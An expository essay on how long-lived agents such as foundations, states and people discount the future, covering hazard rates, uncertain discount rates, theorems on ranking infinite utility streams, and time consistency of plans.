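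Each share in the last column is also the largest one-off risk of destruction that the agent would accept to become safer. For example, a university on a flood plain might cut its yearly hazard from 1% to 0.1% by moving to higher ground, but the move itself could ruin it. The university should accept up to a 45% chance of ruin if δ = 0.99, but only up to about 7% if δ = 0.9. A patient agent can therefore be willing to take a large risk once in exchange for lasting safety.

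The two agents differ largely because the cut in hazard is permanent. If the hazard fell to 0.1% for one period and then returned to 1%, the gain would be δ × 0.009 × V. That is 0.45 for the agent with δ = 0.99 and 0.07 for the agent with δ = 0.9, a ratio of about six. A patient agent should therefore give up much more than an impatient one for protection that lasts, such as a sound building or a durable constitution, but only moderately more for a guard who leaves at the end of the year.

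The same reduction in hazard also becomes more valuable as an agent gets safer. A small cut in h raises V by about δV² times the size of the cut, so the gain is larger when V is already high. At δ = 0.99, a cut from 1.0% to 0.9% adds 2.6 to the value of the stream, whereas a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 7.5. An agent that has already removed most of its hazard may therefore have good reason to work on the rest. But the last tenth of a percentage point may be much harder to remove. If each halving of the hazard takes the same effort, the returns diminish, because going from 1% to 0.5% adds 16.6, more than twice as much as going from 0.2% to 0.1%.

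These figures don't depend on how the agent becomes safer. Two neighbouring states both lower h by guaranteeing each other's borders, but a state may lower its own h just as much by removing its neighbour. If the hazard falls to 0.1%, the later stream is worth 91.0 either way. The choice between the two depends on their drawbacks and risks, including those of conflict. The calculation therefore shows that a patient agent values security, but not that it prefers a stable arrangement with others.

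### When the agent does not know its hazard

So far the agent has known its hazard rate, and a known constant hazard gives the same discount rate at every delay. Real agents usually have to guess their hazard rate. Suppose a new foundation thinks it is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1% chance of closing each year, or fragile, with a 10% chance. Its average hazard in the first year is 5.5%. If that rate continued, the foundation would have a 6% chance of lasting fifty years. Its actual chance is about 31%, because a sturdy foundation has a 61% chance of lasting that long and a fragile one less than 1%.

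A foundation that reaches its fiftieth year is therefore almost certainly sturdy, and its expected hazard for the next year is only about 1.1%. It should use this figure when planning now for its fifty-first year, because those plans matter only if it survives until then.

The average of the two hazards also gives a poor estimate of the foundation's value. If δ = 0.99, a steady benefit is worth 50.3 to a sturdy foundation and 9.2 to a fragile one, or 29.7 on average. The average hazard of 5.5% gives only 15.5.

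Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can produce hyperbolic discounting. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the method, which is to weight the survival curve for each possible hazard by the probability that this hazard is the true one. Suppose the agent's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. The chance of surviving to time t is then

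∫ (1/k)e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. The discount rate at time t is k/(1 + kt). If k is 5% a year, the rate starts at 5%, halves after twenty years and is about 0.8% after a century. The agent gives a benefit a century away a weight of 0.17, whereas a known hazard of 5% would give it less than 0.01.

How quickly the rate falls depends on how uncertain the agent is. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general formula in which a parameter n controls the spread of possible hazards:

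G(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n)

Setting n = 1 gives Sozou's curve. As n increases, the possible hazards cluster around the mean k, and the curve approaches exponential discounting. So an agent that has studied its risks closely may give distant benefits less weight than one that knows only the average.

Dasgupta and Maskin warn that Sozou's account cannot explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. Asked in February, most people would probably choose seven hours of tax work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but want to postpone it when April came. If their discounting came from an unknown hazard, they should instead become more determined to finish early. Each week that the chore doesn't go away is evidence that the hazard is low, so by late March they should discount the later date less.

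Despite this objection, Sozou's explanation still works for experiments that offer people several delays on a single occasion. Halevy says all the experiments he knew of on this pattern took place at a single point in time. They showed that people are more patient when choosing between two distant dates than between two near ones, which a falling expected hazard can explain without anyone changing their mind.

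Human mortality is another difficulty, because the risk of death rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people do not know how frail they are. A person who reaches sixty has learned that she is probably less frail than she might have been, and if this outweighs the effect of ageing, the risk of death she expects will fall. His model shows that this is possible, but not that most people reason this way.

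Doubt about promises is a more natural source of a falling hazard over short delays. Halevy suggests that someone may fear that a promise of money in a week will be broken, yet think that a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another week. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) model such doubt as a gradual decay of the promised payoff, which adds to pure time preference a discount rate that declines with the waiting time. Sozou's explanation also requires people to value a delayed reward at exactly its expected value. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this assumption excludes any dislike of waiting itself, so researchers have to test it separately from the claim that confidence declines hyperbolically.

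### When the agent does not know the discount rate

An agent that is sure to survive may still not know what return its money will earn over the next few centuries. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that such an agent should average the possible discount factors, which are the weights it gives to future payoffs, rather than the possible discount rates. The two methods give similar results over short periods but vastly different ones over centuries.

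Suppose the rate is either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the average weight is falling at each date.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Discount rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 1.1% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 | 0.009 | 1.0% |

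The average rate of 3% would give an outcome a century away a weight of 0.05, about a quarter of the correct figure. Almost all of the average weight comes from the 1% case, because a century of compounding reduces the weight in the 5% case to almost nothing.

Weitzman's proof generalises this observation. The discount rate at any date is an average of the possible rates, each counted in proportion to its probability multiplied by the weight it leaves on that date. As time t passes, the importance of any higher rate r relative to the lowest possible rate, r_min, shrinks in proportion to e^(−(r − r_min)t). This approaches zero, so eventually only the lowest rate matters. A low initial probability only delays this result. If the 1% rate had only a 1% chance of being correct, it would still supply half of the average weight after about 115 years.

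Weitzman's result applies to comparisons between two distant dates. If the rate is certain to be 3% for the next fifty years, everything after that loses 78% of its weight before uncertainty about the rate has any effect. The result therefore doesn't justify using the lowest rate from today, and an outcome in four hundred years may still have very little weight.

The argument also requires rates to persist. If the rate were picked at random from 1% and 5% every year, a long run of low years would be very unlikely, and the discount rate would stay at about 2.98% for ever. Weitzman acknowledges that if rates eventually return to a fixed average, his result can hold for distant centuries and fail for more distant millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) applies the argument to two centuries of American interest rates. It uses one model in which rates can drift without limit and another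 in which they return to an average, and the historical data could not show which was right. An agent planning for centuries may have to choose between such models without enough evidence to tell which is right.

A puzzle remains about which quantity to average. Instead of averaging what a future pound is worth today, an agent could average what a pound invested today will become. After a century, it will be £2.72 at 1% and £148 at 5%. The average is about £76, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, and over longer periods the rate implied by this method rises towards the highest possible one. Gollier and Weitzman (2010) conclude in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* that the two methods agree when agents choose their spending optimally, and that the long-run rate then declines towards its lowest possible value. Part of the reason is that a pound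 does less good in a world that high returns have made rich, so a simple average of future pounds gives the rich outcome too much weight.

Governments have acted on this reasoning. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports that Britain and France had adopted discount rates that decline with the length of a project, while the United States still used a constant rate at the time.

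### Patient agents with poor forecasts

An agent may also seem impatient because it cannot tell how good later outcomes will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, compare such an agent to a driver who sees a pothole ahead and thinks it is small. When she hits it and finds it is large, nobody concludes that she didn't care about the future.

Their model contains no time preference at all. The agent wants to know u, the true value of an event t periods away, and can imagine the event only roughly. Its estimate is s = u + ε, where ε is random error with an average of zero. The agent also has a prior expectation, μ, for events of this kind. A rational agent relies less on its estimate when the error is likely to be large, so its forecast is

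μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + (variance of ε)/(variance of u))

If the error variance grows in proportion to the delay, this becomes D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance for a delay of one period divided by the variance of u. Sozou obtained the same curve from unknown hazards. With α = 0.1 and a prior expectation of zero, the agent on average forecasts a benefit of 10 as 5 when it is ten periods away, and as 0.9 when it is a hundred periods away. An observer who knew the true values would think the agent was discounting steeply.

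The resemblance to discounting depends on the prior expectation being near zero. If the agent expects such events to be worth 5 and the true value is 3, its average forecast for ten periods ahead will be 4, so it overvalues the later benefit. Noise makes an agent less sensitive to differences between distant outcomes, which looks like impatience when the distant outcome is unusually good. Gabaix and Laibson defend their choice of zero by arguing that actual events tend to be more extreme than prior expectations.

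Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task. When a task with similar timing resembled foraging, the same monkeys showed very little discounting. A fixed time preference would have affected both tasks, so the monkeys probably misunderstood the abstract one. They also cite a programme by Liebman and Luttmer (2015) that explained to older American workers the advantages of claiming their state pension later. A year afterwards, early retirement was four percentage points lower. Better forecasts could explain this, or the programme may simply have persuaded people to wait.

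The right remedy for a long-lived agent's discounting depends on its cause. If a foundation undervalues work on distant problems because it cannot picture the results, it can commission research, and its apparent impatience should decline as its forecasts improve. If the foundation is likely to close, research alone will not help, and it should spend on reserves or better governance. Gabaix and Laibson's agents sometimes reverse an earlier choice when they get new information, but they do not want to bind themselves in advance because they have no self-control problem.

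### Do people who expect to live longer show more patience?

The survival formula predicts that longer-lived agents will be more patient, other things being equal. Sunde, Falk and Hermle tested this prediction in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, using survey data from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey asked each person to choose five times between €100 today and a larger sum in twelve months, with each new offer depending on the previous answer. It also asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to give up something now for a greater benefit later. The survey's designers selected these two questions because they best predicted how German students chose when real money was at stake. The choices between sums make up about 71% of the combined score, and the self-rating makes up the rest.

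Older people have fewer years left, so simply comparing the patience of younger and older people would confuse the effect of life expectancy with that of age. To separate the two, Sunde and colleagues took the expected remaining years for each age, sex and country from United Nations life tables, then removed the average differences between countries, between ages and between men and women. This let them test whether the gap in patience between, for example, a twenty-year-old and a fifty-year-old varies across countries in line with the gap in their expected remaining years.

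Ten more years of expected life was associated with an increase in patience of 16.3% of a standard deviation, slightly more than the difference between men and women in the same analysis. Accounting for education, income, mathematical confidence, religion and language hardly changed the result. It also held when the researchers replaced remaining years with a measure based on the chance of dying within the next year.

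When Sunde and colleagues accounted for how many years people had left, patience rose with age until about sixty and then levelled off or fell slightly. Without that adjustment, patience seems to decline steadily as people get older. Age itself may therefore do little to make people impatient, and the apparent decline may come from having fewer years left.

Life expectancy was linked mainly to patience. It had no clear relation to trust, altruism or willingness to take risks, and a weaker positive relation to willingness to return favours. Sunde and colleagues suggest that returning a favour is partly an investment in a relationship that will bring benefits later. The lack of a clear link with trust or altruism is a reason not to infer that longer lives make people more cooperative in general.

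People who thought well of their country's institutions were also more patient, which fits the idea that people discount promises they do not expect others to keep. Sunde and colleagues report a similar link between patience and the quality of the institutions people had lived under, but their estimates of that link are too imprecise to support it.

The study cannot establish that longer life expectancy causes patience. It measured each person only once, and some other factor that varies by age within countries could affect both patience and life expectancy. Patient people may also live longer. Among people with very few years left, patience rose again as life expectancy fell, and a simulation that assumed patient people were less likely to die reproduced this pattern.

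The low yearly chance of death also raises doubt about the mechanism. In the United States, it is only about 1% to 1.6% at sixty-five, according to the life-table figures that Tannira and Bettencourt quote, and it is generally lower for younger adults. A difference of one percentage point should barely affect a choice between money now and money in a year. If longer life expectancy does make people more patient, it probably does so partly through education, habits of planning or confidence in the future, and not only by improving the odds of surviving to collect the money.

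Someone who discounts money at 17% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year would still discount it at about 16% if she could not die. For an agent whose total rate is 2%, removing the same risk would cut the rate in half. Long life therefore greatly reduces discounting only in agents that are already patient.

Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that much of the remaining discount arises because rewards may spoil while people wait, or because waiting may mean missing other opportunities. Uncertain growth also matters. In their model, an agent that dislikes risk subtracts ησ²/2 from a reward's expected growth rate, where σ measures how widely growth varies and η measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. With η = 2 and σ = 20% a year, the reduction is four percentage points, several times the annual risk of death for most adults.

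This effect grows sharply near subsistence. In the model, a person whose income is only 10% above the minimum she needs to live is eleven times as averse to a proportional loss as a rich person with the same tastes. She may refuse to wait for a larger but uncertain reward even if she expects to live for another fifty years. An institution with thin reserves could be in the same position, and a larger endowment might then increase its patience more than a longer charter would.

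## What goes wrong when an endless future is not discounted

An agent with no time preference and no hazard has a discount factor, δ, of 1. Its effective horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is infinite, and the discounted sum becomes a plain sum with no last term. One unit of benefit a year forever adds up to infinity, and so do two units a year. An agent that compares only totals ranks these plans equally, although the second is better in every year. Some streams of benefits have no total. If gains and losses of 1 alternate, starting with a gain, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

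The expected total of a steady benefit is finite if the agent faces a known, constant hazard, but it may be infinite if the hazard is unknown. On Sozou's curve, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), so the agent is certain to end one day but its expected lifetime is infinite. Infinite totals are therefore a problem for some mortal agents too.

### Koopmans's postulates

Economists have tried to find out whether any rule could rank endless streams without favouring early dates. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not assume a discount factor. He considered a utility function that gives every endless programme of consumption a number, with higher numbers for better programmes, and imposed five postulates on it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains them in roughly these terms:

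- Continuity: a slight change in a programme never causes a drastic change in its utility.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a difference.
- Non-complementarity: the first period does not affect how the agent ranks what follows, and what follows does not affect how it ranks the first period.
- Stationarity: putting the same first period in front of two programmes leaves their order unchanged.
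- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that these postulates imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". In those classes, an agent facing one good period and one worse period prefers to have the good one first. Deriving Samuelson's discounted sum also requires assuming that utility is additive across periods.

The source of impatience is easiest to see when utility is additive, with the form w₀u₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where each w is the weight on one period. Stationarity makes each weight the same multiple, δ, of the one before, and sensitivity means the first weight is not zero. If the benefit in every period rises by a tiny amount ε, utility rises by ε times the sum of the weights. Continuity requires that rise to be small when ε is small, so the weights must have a finite sum, which is possible only if δ is below 1.

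HET Website offers a different intuition. Two programmes differ only in their first year, and both are then delayed by adding an identical year at the start. The delayed programmes have more in common, so the gap in value between them should be smaller. But a neutralist, who weights all years equally, can reply that the gap is one year's benefit in both cases.

Continuity is harder to dismiss, though it also rules out a preference a neutral agent might have. Such an agent would give up 1 now to gain ε every year for ever, however small ε is, because the gains eventually add up to more than 1. But it would not give up 1 if ε were zero, so its choice changes abruptly there, which violates continuity.

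### Equal treatment of dates

Later theorems use two conditions that seem natural for a neutral agent. Equal treatment of dates means that rearranging benefits among finitely many dates doesn't change how good a stream is. Preference for improvements means that one stream is better than another if it gives more benefit on at least one date and no less on any other.

Diamond (1965) showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that no ranking of all streams satisfies these two conditions and continuity. Continuity here measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference in any one period.

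To see why, suppose a stream's yearly benefits include every fraction from 0 to 1 exactly once. Raising the benefit of 0 to 1 makes the stream better. We can also get the same collection of benefits from the original stream through small changes, by raising 0 to 1/1000, 1/1000 to 2/1000, and so on until 999/1000 becomes 1. No year's benefit changes by more than 1/1000, and the result is a rearrangement of the improved stream, so equal treatment makes the two equally good. The changes can be as small as we like, so there are streams arbitrarily close to the original that are as good as the improved one. By continuity, the original must be as good too, which contradicts the improved stream being better.

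Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the assumption of continuity in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (2003). They proved that no function assigning a real number to each stream can satisfy both equal treatment and preference for improvements, even if each year's benefit can only be 0 or 1.

Their argument works by counting:

1. Label each year with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For any real number r between 0 and 1, build a stream with a benefit of 1 in every year whose label is below r, and 0 in the others.
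2. Add a single extra benefit to the stream for r. This is an improvement, so the improved stream gets a higher number, and there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. The stream for any larger number s has infinitely many more benefits than the stream for r. Equal treatment allows us to move the one extra benefit to a year in which the stream for s also has a benefit. The stream for s is therefore still better, and its gap lies entirely above the gap for r.
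4. Every real number r now has its own separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction. But there are too many real numbers to pair each with a different fraction, so the function cannot exist.

A complete ranking can still meet both of Basu and Mitra's conditions if it doesn't have to be expressed in numbers, as Svensson showed in *Equity Among Generations* (1980). His proof supplies no usable rule, though, and mathematicians later showed that no such ranking can be written down explicitly.

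### What the theorems leave open

An agent that wants to rank endless streams must therefore either drop equal treatment and discount, or do without continuity, numerical values or a complete ranking. The theorems don't show which loss is smallest. A neutralist may accept an abrupt change between no gain and a tiny permanent gain, since even a tiny permanent gain lasts forever.

The theorems also don't support any particular discount rate. Discounted sums with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.999999 both satisfy Koopmans's postulates, but the first gives practically no weight to an outcome a hundred periods away, while the second gives it 99.99% of the weight of an immediate outcome. Anyone who uses these results to defend a rate of 3% a year needs a separate argument for that number.

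*The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* describes Koopmans as "quite uncomfortable" with his theorem, citing what he wrote in 1964 and 1972. In a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he recalled that no utility function of all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also meets the other reasonable postulates. Yet in the same paper he proposed valuing an extra unit of consumption per worker, measured from a baseline path, equally in any future decade.

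### Comparing running totals

A baseline helps because the difference between two plans may have a finite sum even when neither plan does. Ramsey used a baseline in 1928, adding up how far each year's well-being fell short of the best attainable level.

Under the overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed in the 1960s, one plan overtakes another if its running total is always higher from some date onwards. This comparison needs no fixed baseline. For example, a plan that yields two units a year immediately overtakes a plan that yields one.

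Suppose a city receives a benefit of 1 a year, and a reform would lower this year's benefit by 1,000 but raise the benefit to 2 in every later year. After T years, the total is T without the reform and 2T − 1,001 with it. The total is higher with the reform from year 1,002 onwards, so the city should carry it out. If the reform brought no lasting gain, the total would stay 1,000 lower for ever, and the city should refuse.

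If an agent doesn't discount the future, a loss in a single year still makes a plan worse when nothing later makes up for it, though that loss can never outweigh a permanent gain. This is a counterexample to the HET Website's suggestion that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all.

Overtaking leaves some plans unranked. Suppose plan A yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while plan B yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 for A and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 for B, so the lead changes every year. According to the HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, Koopmans turned to discounting because he wanted a complete ordering. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that assigning a number to each stream cannot reproduce even the ranking that overtaking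 does provide.

### The long-run average

Another way to avoid infinite totals is to use the long-run average, which is the limit of the average yearly benefit over the first T years as T increases. It is 1 for a plan that yields a benefit of 1 every year and 2 for a plan that yields 2.

A finite loss, however large or long, does not change the long-run average. If the city spends 1,000 on a reform that achieves nothing, its average over T years falls by 1,000/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. A thousand years of famine followed by ordinary life has the same long-run average as ordinary life from the start. Even an infinite total loss can leave the average unchanged if the losses are rare enough. A city that loses 1 in years 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has lost only 7 by year 1,000,000, although its total loss grows without limit.

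HET Website's complaint is correct here because no single generation affects the result. The average is reasonable for comparing ways of running a machine with trivial start-up costs, but it is a poor guide for an agent that has to live through the early period.

Some streams have no long-run average either. If the benefit is 1 for one year, 0 for two years, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the running average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

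### Best for every discount factor close to 1

The statistician David Blackwell proposed a more discriminating test in 1962. A policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. The agent still discounts, but its choice must not depend on the exact factor above that threshold.

For the city, the discounted gain from the reform is

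δ/(1 − δ) − 1,000

This is positive whenever δ is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The reform is therefore Blackwell optimal. If the reform brings no lasting gain, it reduces the discounted sum by 1,000 at every discount factor, so the city should refuse it.

Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists if the agent faces finitely many situations and has finitely many actions in each. This is because there are then only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each situation. The values of any two of these policies, as functions of δ, either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the ranking of the policies stops changing once δ is above the last crossing.

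But the threshold depends on the problem. A reform that costs a million instead of a thousand needs a discount factor above about 0.999999, so no single factor below 1 is high enough for every choice.

Blackwell's test also ranks plans A and B. The discounted sum of A exceeds that of B by (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ below 1. This difference comes entirely from timing and shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Under the same test, a benefit of 1 this year ranks above the same benefit next year, but below a benefit next year that is even slightly larger. An agent that follows the test therefore uses dates only to break ties.

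| Choice | Overtaking | Long-run average | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,000 once to gain 1 in every later year | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Pay 1,000 once for no lasting gain | Refuse | Tie | Refuse |
| A benefit of 1 this year or next year | Tie | Tie | This year |
| Plan A or plan B | No ranking | Tie | Plan A |

### Paying for a permanently better state

All three criteria favour the city's reform, and would do so for any finite initial loss. An agent that follows any of them should accept a loss of a million for a gain of 0.001 a year, even though recovering the loss would take a billion years. An agent that discounts should accept a loss of at most δ/(1 − δ) now for a gain of 1 in every later year. This limit is 9 if δ = 0.9, 99 if δ = 0.99 and 999 if δ = 0.999.

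HET Website extends the objection with a harsher case, in which starving the first generation to death would slightly improve life for all later ones. Discounting blocks the sacrifice if the gains are small enough, but a large enough gain justifies it at any positive discount factor. Ruling it out altogether would require a moral limit on what an agent may do to some people for the sake of others, which no choice of δ provides.

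How long the new state lasts matters as much as how good it is. If the reform has a 1% chance of collapsing permanently each year, its expected total gain is 100 times its yearly gain, and even a fully patient city should sacrifice no more than that to get it. Full patience justifies unlimited sacrifice only when the expected total gain is unlimited, and few real agents can be confident of that. As with security, the calculation is the same whether the better state comes from a treaty or from conquest.

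The criteria also differ on when to act. Under overtaking, the city should begin at once, because each year of delay loses 1 and brings no offsetting gain. Under the long-run average, the city has a reason to reform at some point but never a reason to do so this year, because the average is the same whether it reforms now or in a million years.

Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes a compromise based on two axioms, which require that neither the present nor the future dictate the ranking. One criterion that fits them adds together a discounted sum and a term for the long run. Suppose the city discounts with δ = 0.9 and adds a bonus of b to any plan that eventually includes the reform. Each year's gain is worth little to it now, so reforming after n years is worth

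b − 991 × 0.9ⁿ

compared with never reforming. This increases with every year of delay. Never reforming loses the bonus, but reforming next year is always better than reforming this year, so the city has no best date.

### A stock that grows while it is left alone

The philosopher John Pollock described a purer case in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him asking when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever. Suppose the wine is worth n if its owner drinks it after n years and nothing if she never does. If she is fully patient and certain to survive, then whatever date she picks, drinking a year later would be better. An owner who asks each year whether to wait one more year will always wait, so she never drinks the wine, which is the worst result.

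None of the three criteria gives the owner a best date to drink the bottle. Under overtaking, each plan to drink is worse than a plan to drink a year later. The long-run average is zero for every plan, including never drinking, because one bottle adds nothing to an average over endless time. No date passes Blackwell's test, because the best date gets later without limit as δ approaches 1. With δ = 0.99, it is best to drink after either 99 or 100 years, which are equally good, and with δ = 0.999, after about a thousand. Blackwell's guarantee does not apply because the bottle can reach any age, so its owner has infinitely many possible situations to plan for.

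Discounting solves the problem here only because the wine improves by a fixed amount each year. If its value grew by 3% a year, an owner who discounted at 1% would also wait for ever.

A foundation's endowment can behave like the wine. Suppose a fund of £100 million earns 4% a year after inflation, and each pound does the same amount of good whenever it is spent. The foundation could spend £4 million a year indefinitely. If it spent nothing for eighteen years, the fund would double, and it could then spend about £8 million a year. By year thirty-six, it would have spent more in total under the second plan, and the second plan would stay ahead. But waiting thirty-six years and then spending about £16 million a year would eventually overtake that plan too. If spending more brings sharply diminishing returns, or if urgent needs go unmet in the meantime, waiting longer may stop doing more good.

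Koopmans found a similar case in the theory of economic growth. His paper in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences volume describes a nation that saves now so that people can consume more later. If the planner gives some weight to population size, the planner can always increase utility by postponing the reward for the initial sacrifice further.

Endless postponement is less serious when the improvement has a limit. If the wine is worth 10 − 10/n after n years, it is worth 9.9 after a century, and waiting longer adds less than 0.1. There is still no best date, but the owner can choose one that is nearly as good as any other, whereas with the original wine every date is far worse than some later one.

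Pollock later concluded that an agent should find a good plan and improve it as better ones come along, rather than try to find the best overall plan. In *Thinking about Acting*, which he summarises in *Publications* (Pollock 2013), he argues that there may be no best plan, and that if there is one, a real agent cannot compute it.

This is sensible advice for most problems, but if the owner follows it she will never drink the wine, because every year it is better to wait another year. She does well only if at some point she stops improving her plan, for example by choosing to drink after a thousand years and keeping to that date. Her preferences never change, so she is time-consistent throughout. Yet in the thousandth year she will have to open the bottle even though she would rather wait another year.

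## Whether an agent will keep to its own plans

The owner of the EverBetter Wine is time-consistent, but some agents choose a plan and then abandon it when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A student might decide in March to start revising in April, then in April put it off until May. If a persistent agent behaves like this, the weight it now gives the distant future is a poor guide to what it will do later.

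In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will still carry it out, assuming that all her expectations prove correct. His answer depends on whether the weight of a later benefit is set by its calendar date or by its delay, meaning its distance from the present. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches. If he gives it little weight because it is months away, its weight will probably rise.

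### Strotz's theorem

Suppose that weights depend only on delay, and let D(t) be the weight on a benefit t periods away, with D(0) = 1. An agent that compares a benefit at delay t with another at delay t + 1 needs to know only the ratio of their weights, D(t + 1)/D(t). One period later, both benefits are one period closer and the ratio is D(t)/D(t − 1). If the two ratios differ, there is some pair of benefits that the agent will rank one way now and the other way later. To rule this out, the ratio must be the same at every delay. Calling it δ gives D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ² and in general

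D(t) = δᵗ

This is exponential discounting, the rule in Samuelson's formula. Strotz proved that, when weights depend only on delay, it is the only rule that guarantees time consistency. The theorem assumes that the agent adds up weighted benefits and learns nothing new. It also assumes that when the agent makes its plan affects neither its available options nor the value of a benefit on the date it arrives.

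Hyperbolic discounting breaks the rule. In its simplest form the weight is 1/(1 + t), with t in days here. The table shows how an agent with these weights compares 100 on one day with 150 on the next.

| Days until the 100 | Value of the 100 | Value of the 150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 150 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

Ten days before the choice, and again five days before, the agent plans to wait for the 150. One day before, it is indifferent, and when the choice arrives it takes the 100. An exponential discounter would prefer the same option at every distance, waiting for the 150 if its daily δ were above two thirds and taking the 100 if δ were lower.

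Such reversals can leave an agent with nothing. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3, but at the second it decides to wait again for the 3/4. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would plan from the start to take the 3/4 at the third step, and would do so. Endless postponement can therefore come from short-sightedness as well as from full patience like that of the wine's owner.

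### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The agent in the table prefers the 100 when it is immediate and the 150 when both are distant. That alone does not make it inconsistent, because it could express both preferences on the same day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties:

- Stationarity: at any one moment, postponing two benefits by the same amount does not change which one the agent prefers.
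- Time invariance: an agent that faces the same choice at a later date, with the same delays, decides in the same way.
- Time consistency: the agent's ranking of two benefits on fixed dates does not change as those dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and consistency imply the third. Suppose an agent is time-invariant and consistent, and today it prefers 100 now to 150 tomorrow. Time invariance means that in ten days it will prefer 100 at once to 150 a day later. Consistency means that it already prefers 100 in ten days to 150 in eleven, as stationarity requires. The agent in the table is time-invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be consistent.

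Koopmans used stationarity in his postulates. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, quote him explaining that it concerns only the preferences that guide present decisions and implies nothing about later preferences. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own. Someone may want wine on one particular day and never disagree with her later self about it.

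Halevy tested all three properties on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 at once and various sums a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same sums in five. Four weeks later, they faced the first choice again. Of 117 students, 56 were time-consistent, and 15 of those were not stationary. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had been stationary in the first session. The hyperbolic model predicts choices that are time-invariant but not stationary. Only 12 students fit that pattern, and only 3 of those were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones.

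The sums were small and the delays short, and some students may have been low on cash on one of the two dates. The experiment still shows that researchers cannot tell from one day's answers whether people will keep to their plans. It also fits the earlier point that an agent that discounts hyperbolically because of an unknown hazard need not change its mind.

### Consistency without exponential discounting

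Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that weights depend only on delay. Their agent has a separate list of weights for each date on which it makes a decision, so its attitude to time can change as it ages. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment they consider if and only if each later list is a rescaled copy of the first:

dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards

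Here dₖ(t) is the weight the agent gives to date t when it decides at date k, and αₖ is a scaling factor. Rescaling doesn't change the agent's choices, because a choice between two dates depends only on the ratio of their weights. Strotz's theorem is the special case in which weights also depend only on delay. Moving every benefit one period closer must then multiply all the weights by the same number, and only exponential weights have this property.

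Weights that depend on calendar dates can therefore have any shape. A foundation that will close in 2060 might give every year until then equal weight and later years none. Its plans are consistent because the years it cares about stay the same. If it instead always looked 34 years ahead, it would start to care about another year every January, and it could postpone its work like the agent that sees only two steps.

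An agent can also become more patient with age without breaking its plans, as long as it always gives the same relative weights to the same ages. Suppose a woman of 20 discounts by 10% between ages 20 and 21, but by only 2% between 60 and 61. If she still applies the 2% at 60, she is consistent. But if she discounts every future year by 10% when she is 20, and every future year by 2% when she is 60, she will want to undo some of the plans she made for her old age.

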